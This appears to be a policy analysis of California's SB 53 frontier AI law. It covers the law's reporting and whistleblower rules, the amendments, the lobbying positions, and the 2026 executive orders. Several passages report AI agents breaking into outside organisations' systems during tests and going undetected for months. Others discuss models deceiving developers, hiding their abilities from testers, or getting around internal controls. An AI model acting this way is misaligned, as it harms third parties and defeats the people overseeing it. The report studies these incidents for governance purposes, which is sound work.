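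Other companies found similar events once they looked. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's disclosure. In three cases, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of real organisations because an outside company running the tests had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The instructions had told the model that it had no internet access. Guru stressed that the models had not escaped from a closed environment. The case for reporting these events is weaker, because she described a mistake about the setting and not a model deceiving Anthropic. She also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. If it also falls outside the statute's definition, reporting that case would have been voluntary whatever had happened.

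Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 covered none of these events. Snow acknowledged that what the state knew about the summer's incidents came from voluntary public disclosure. Arnold and Llerena note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in the same terms as SB 53, so the gap extends beyond California.

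A mandatory report might not have told the state much more. It would have contained the four required items, and the public would not have seen it. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced. But a company that volunteers information can also limit it. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. Their review covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI has since asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation.

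### Protection for whistleblowers

The whistleblower chapter lets employees alert the state earlier than an incident report would, because it does not require anyone to have been harmed. It applies to every frontier developer and protects covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency chapter.

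The law's whistleblower protections define a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than its reporting rules do. Their definition covers all foundation models, not only frontier models, and includes unauthorised access to weights that causes only property loss. Someone who guards a smaller model's weights against theft is therefore probably a covered employee, even though the company might not have to report a theft.

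The employee may report the problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which keeps the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The list of recipients does not include journalists or OES, so an employee who reported through OES's incident portal would have to look to other laws for protection.

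A developer may not adopt or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents these disclosures, so a non-disclosure agreement cannot stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either in writing every year or through a permanent workplace notice, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee using it needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, but a report accusing one of them of wrongdoing need not go to that person.

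If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety tester two weeks after she writes to the Attorney General, citing cost cuts. She must show that her letter more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. She can ask for a court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her reasonable legal fees.

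### Is the protection an illusion?

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which bars employers from silencing or punishing employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a legal violation. One argument against the new chapter is that this law was enough, and for reporting violations it largely was. SB 53 confirms that employees outside the safety teams can use section 1102.5 to report breaches of the new law. Because a large developer violates SB 53 when it breaks its own framework, a sales engineer who discovers the company has skipped a promised safety test can report it under the general law.

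The general law offers much weaker protection when a danger doesn't involve breaking a rule. Suppose a company releases a model that its internal tests suggest could help a novice build a biological weapon. If the company's framework does not oblige it to withhold such a model, the release may not violate any rule. A covered employee could still report the danger under SB 53, but a product manager who had read the same test results probably could not rely on either law.

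Critics argue that the chapter leaves out too many people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objected that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The September 2025 amendments removed contractors, who matter a great deal in this industry because outside firms do much of the testing. In Anthropic's case, an outside company ran the tests in which models reached real organisations. If an employee of that company had noticed the open connection and warned the Attorney General, the chapter would not have protected them. The ban on gagging contracts also does not cover outside investigators, so it would not have prevented the limits that METR and Redwood Research accepted.

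Safety staff at a frontier developer can now report a lawful but dangerous practice and turn to a court if the company retaliates. "Illusion" is therefore too strong for their protection, though it is close to accurate for contractors. How often employees use the protections should become clearer after 1 January 2027, when the Attorney General must start producing a yearly anonymised report on the disclosures the office has reviewed.

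## Who supported SB 53, who opposed it, and how have positions moved?

When SB 53 reached its final votes in September 2025, one frontier developer, Anthropic, was on record supporting it, and the main business associations were on record opposing it. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Assembly privacy committee's September analysis lists 56 supporters, counting Encode three times under different names. They include the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the University of California, which stood to host CalCompute. Other supporters included the Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and Redwood Research, which later helped review OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

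Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. By September, three more associations had joined them, including the Consumer Technology Association. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Registered opposition grew over the summer even though Wiener made substantial concessions, but the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

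Anthropic was not on the July list of supporters. In its September letter, it argued that the bill would make binding what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did voluntarily. It wrote that without the bill, competition would give companies growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also concluded that much of the law codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause development, because that promise was only in the company's voluntary policy.

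### Where the other large companies stood

Accounts of OpenAI's position differ. Fortune (2026) reported that the company "lobbied against" the bill. Constantin wrote that OpenAI had once fought the law, but the same article gives a milder account, in which OpenAI fought SB 1047 hard and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The committee's lists of supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI.

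OpenAI's letter of August 2025 helps to explain the difference. OpenAI (2025) urged California to harmonise its rules with "emerging global standards" and to avoid duplicating the requirements of similar democratic governments. It said it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI and had agreed to federal testing of its models. According to Kim (2026), in a Korean-language report for iNews24, OpenAI also told Newsom that California should pass no AI law that might drive start-ups out of the state. OpenAI did not register against the bill, but the approach it argued for would have made a separate California law largely redundant, so "withheld its endorsement" is accurate but understates its position.

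Google and Meta also appear on neither of the committee's lists, but this is weak evidence of neutrality, since a company can leave its lobbying to a trade association. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did not register a position either, but it published its view three days before the final text appeared. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, on the firm's website, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that AI proposals in California and New York risked breaching the US Constitution.

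### Company size or model risk?

The trade associations' main objection to SB 53's scope was that it depends on the developer's size rather than the model's danger. In a letter printed in the committee's July analysis, CalChamber and its allies called the bill both too broad and too narrow because it would cover large, harmless models and miss small, dangerous ones. They cited the governor's working group, which had advised using computing thresholds, if at all, only as a simple first filter. Chamber of Progress wanted the law to depend on a model's capabilities and uses. Its letter also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the July text of SB 53.

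Computing power is a reasonable trigger for duties that consist mainly of paperwork. A test based on capabilities would track the danger more closely, but it would be hard to apply. A company can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts. It learns what a model can do only afterwards, from tests it mostly runs itself, so a company that tested lightly might never discover that the law covered it.

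The weakness of a fixed number is that it goes out of date, an objection the Carnegie Endowment also recorded against SB 1047. Industry complained about this rigidity but also helped to produce it. CalChamber's coalition objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" to update the definition of a covered developer, and the legislature settled for yearly advice instead.

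### Models that someone else has changed

The associations wanted to exempt developers from duties over models that others have modified. They argued that a developer could not feasibly report incidents involving a system it did not control. The issue matters most for open models, which anyone can download and retrain.

The duty is lighter than the objection implies. A developer has 15 days to report an incident from the day it discovers it, so a company that never hears of an accident in someone else's product faces no deadline. SB 53 also doesn't make the original developer pay for damage that a modified model causes. But if the developer of an open model learns from the news that a heavily altered copy has killed someone, the statute does not make clear whether that copy is still one of "its" frontier models. One more sentence in the definitions could have settled this with little loss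 of safety.

### Penalties and time to correct mistakes

CalChamber's coalition called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The July amendments were gentler on minor mistakes than the final law, even though the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Under those amendments, the $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A company that accidentally posted a report a week late and endangered nobody would have paid at most $10,000, or nothing if it was a first violation and the company published the report within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney General. The final law removed the penalty tiers and the grace period. The same company now risks a penalty of up to $1 million, although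 the amount must depend on the severity of the violation, so a late report should fall near the bottom of the range.

A right to correct mistakes is reasonable for a missing web address or a broken link, but it works badly for a transparency report, which is meant to inform people when a model comes out. A company with 60 days to comply after a notice could release a model, wait for the state to object, and then publish the risk summaries two months later without penalty. A grace period limited to trivial errors would have answered the associations' best point without creating that loophole.

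### State law or a federal standard

Neither side regarded a state law as ideal. Anthropic told the committee that frontier AI safety is best handled federally, but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Perault and Ramaswamy argued against state action on constitutional grounds, saying that many state AI bills impose costs outside the state that far outweigh their local benefits. The Constitution's Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts also read it as barring states from burdening the national market excessively, even when Congress has not acted. Frazier, testifying to a House committee in September 2025, linked the regulation of frontier models to national security, which is mainly a federal concern.

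The constitutional argument seems weaker against SB 53 than against laws that dictate how a product must work. A developer can write and post a single framework for the whole world, and the larger companies were already publishing similar documents. The September amendments also barred California's cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, which removed one possible source of differing rules.

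The federal government has nonetheless tried to stop the states. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* described SB 53 as "a top target in Washington" as soon as Newsom signed it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot overturn a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Congress was still deadlocked in August 2026, according to Constantin, and by November California was preparing to extend SB 53.

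Other states have followed California. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that was stricter than SB 53, with 72 hours to report an incident and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law is close enough to California's that The New Republic called it a replica. Illinois followed with SB 315, and Constantin reports that the New York and Illinois laws are both stronger than California's in some respects. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, also supports mandated transparency, calling it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.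 As more states adopt similar definitions, the complaint about a patchwork of state laws becomes weaker, although a company must still track several deadlines and several enforcers.

### Did industry get what it wanted?

In July 2025, the privacy committee mostly strengthened the bill. In September, the legislature removed much of what the committee had added, along with some of the original text.

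| Provision | Text of 8 July | After the July committee amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | Left open | $10 million | $1 million |
| Grace period for minor first violations | None | 30 days | None |
| Contractors as protected whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
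| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Same | Reportable only after death or injury |
| A model first reaching a danger threshold | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
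| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |

Several of the September changes closely match requests in CalChamber's July letter. The coalition had asked the legislature to drop contractors, to let companies use existing model cards as transparency reports, and to exclude risks from publicly available information. It had also asked for a defence for false statements made without bad intent, and the September changes added one for reasonable statements made in good faith.

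The coalition failed to win the 60-day grace period, a trigger based on model risk, the clause on modified models or the removal of the special whistleblower chapter. The lower casualty threshold also stayed in the bill, which the coalition still opposed in September. Even so, industry got more than the bill's sponsors did in the last round.

Defenders of the concessions usually argue that a stronger bill would have failed. The real constraint was Governor Newsom's signature, since the legislature had also passed SB 1047 and he had vetoed it. The Assembly's vote of 59 to 7 for SB 53 therefore doesn't show that Wiener had room to ask for more, and nobody outside the governor's office can know which provisions would have led to a veto.

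The concessions also differ in their effects so far. Dropping the audits has made no difference yet, because they would not have started until 2030. Narrowing which incidents must be reported mattered within a year. Under the July text, OpenAI would arguably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, either as a loss of control that damaged property or as deception of the developer, which was then reportable without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. This change is the best evidence for the critics, because it deprived the state of information the law was supposed to provide and spared companies only the work of writing a short confidential report.

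### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI changed its position on 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company said it supported SB 53 and asked California to extend the law. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

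The change would make the law apply much earlier, since most of the public disclosures it requires are now due only at release. But the proposed definition closely follows what happened to Hugging Face. A model that sabotaged its developer's own safety research, or hid its abilities from the people testing it, might not meet that definition if it left other companies alone.

Some observers questioned OpenAI's motives. An expert told Fortune that the request might protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now spoke of supporting SB 53, given how it had behaved in 2025. He still welcomed the proposal, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to many policymakers. Welcoming it seems right, since the case for monitoring models in training doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

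OpenAI says the request fits a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the national standard. According to Kim, its president, Greg Brockman, has given a large sum to Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single federal standard in place of separate state laws. The two goals are compatible if state laws are only a route to a federal one, but they conflict if Congress overrides state laws before agreeing on a federal standard that is as strong.

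The request reached Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session. The definition of a critical safety incident had not changed by 18 September, when Newsom ordered his officials to study how to widen it.

### Wiener's view and the audit laws

Wiener concluded from the attack that Newsom should have kept to the approach of SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That bill would have applied at the right stage, before training began. It is less certain that it would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI already had safeguards in place and they failed. SB 1047's main advantage would have been to require an outside auditor to check such safeguards and to give the state more power to act when they proved inadequate.

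In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that begin to provide for AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organisations, which would examine AI systems for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes minimum standards for audits under other state laws. SB 53 requires no audits, so a large frontier developer can still choose not to hire any of these organisations.

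### Newsom's September order

Newsom took up that gap on 18 September. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying verification organisations. The agency has until 1 December 2027 to complete the first steps under the auditor law. The order also told the agency to report by 16 November 2026 on whether four changes to the state's AI safety laws would be feasible and effective:

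- Large frontier developers would host verification organisations inside their laboratories for periodic audits. SB 53 leaves outside testing to the company.
- An independent organisation would verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, which nobody has to check at present.
- Every frontier model would need a "kill switch", and outsiders would keep testing whether it worked.
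- Critical safety incidents would include a range of losses of control, among them the kind reported in 2026, even if nobody was hurt.

The order changed none of SB 53's duties, because only the legislature can amend the statute, but it showed how far Newsom had moved. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that he was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom can defend the change because he had asked for evidence in 2024, and the order cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Certification criteria are not due until May 2027, so mandatory audits could hardly start before the second half of that year, though that would still be earlier than the 2030 date the legislature dropped.

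### The November recommendations and the next order

The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, go beyond the questions it was asked. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University.

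The agency's largest proposed change is to have the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. It also wants the state to require independent testing during training, development and deployment. State standards would address the complaint that companies gain by promising little, and could also cover the small developers that SB 53 leaves out. The burden on those developers would depend on standards the state has yet to write.

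The agency also proposes wider incident reporting and a verified plan at each company for shutting down its models. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown. This goes further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which required developers to be able to shut a model down. The last proposal, which has no equivalent in SB 53 or SB 1047, would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would be difficult to enforce because companies already use AI for much of their programming, and someone would have to decide when that use counts as self-improvement.

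None of this is law yet. On 1 December Newsom said he planned to issue a further executive order the following week (Wolffe, 2026, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*). It would let agencies start administrative work on bills that the legislature has not passed. As of 5 December he had not issued it. Newsom said four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations. McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

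Newsom would like a special session, in which new laws could take effect immediately, but the decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on". In November he promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".
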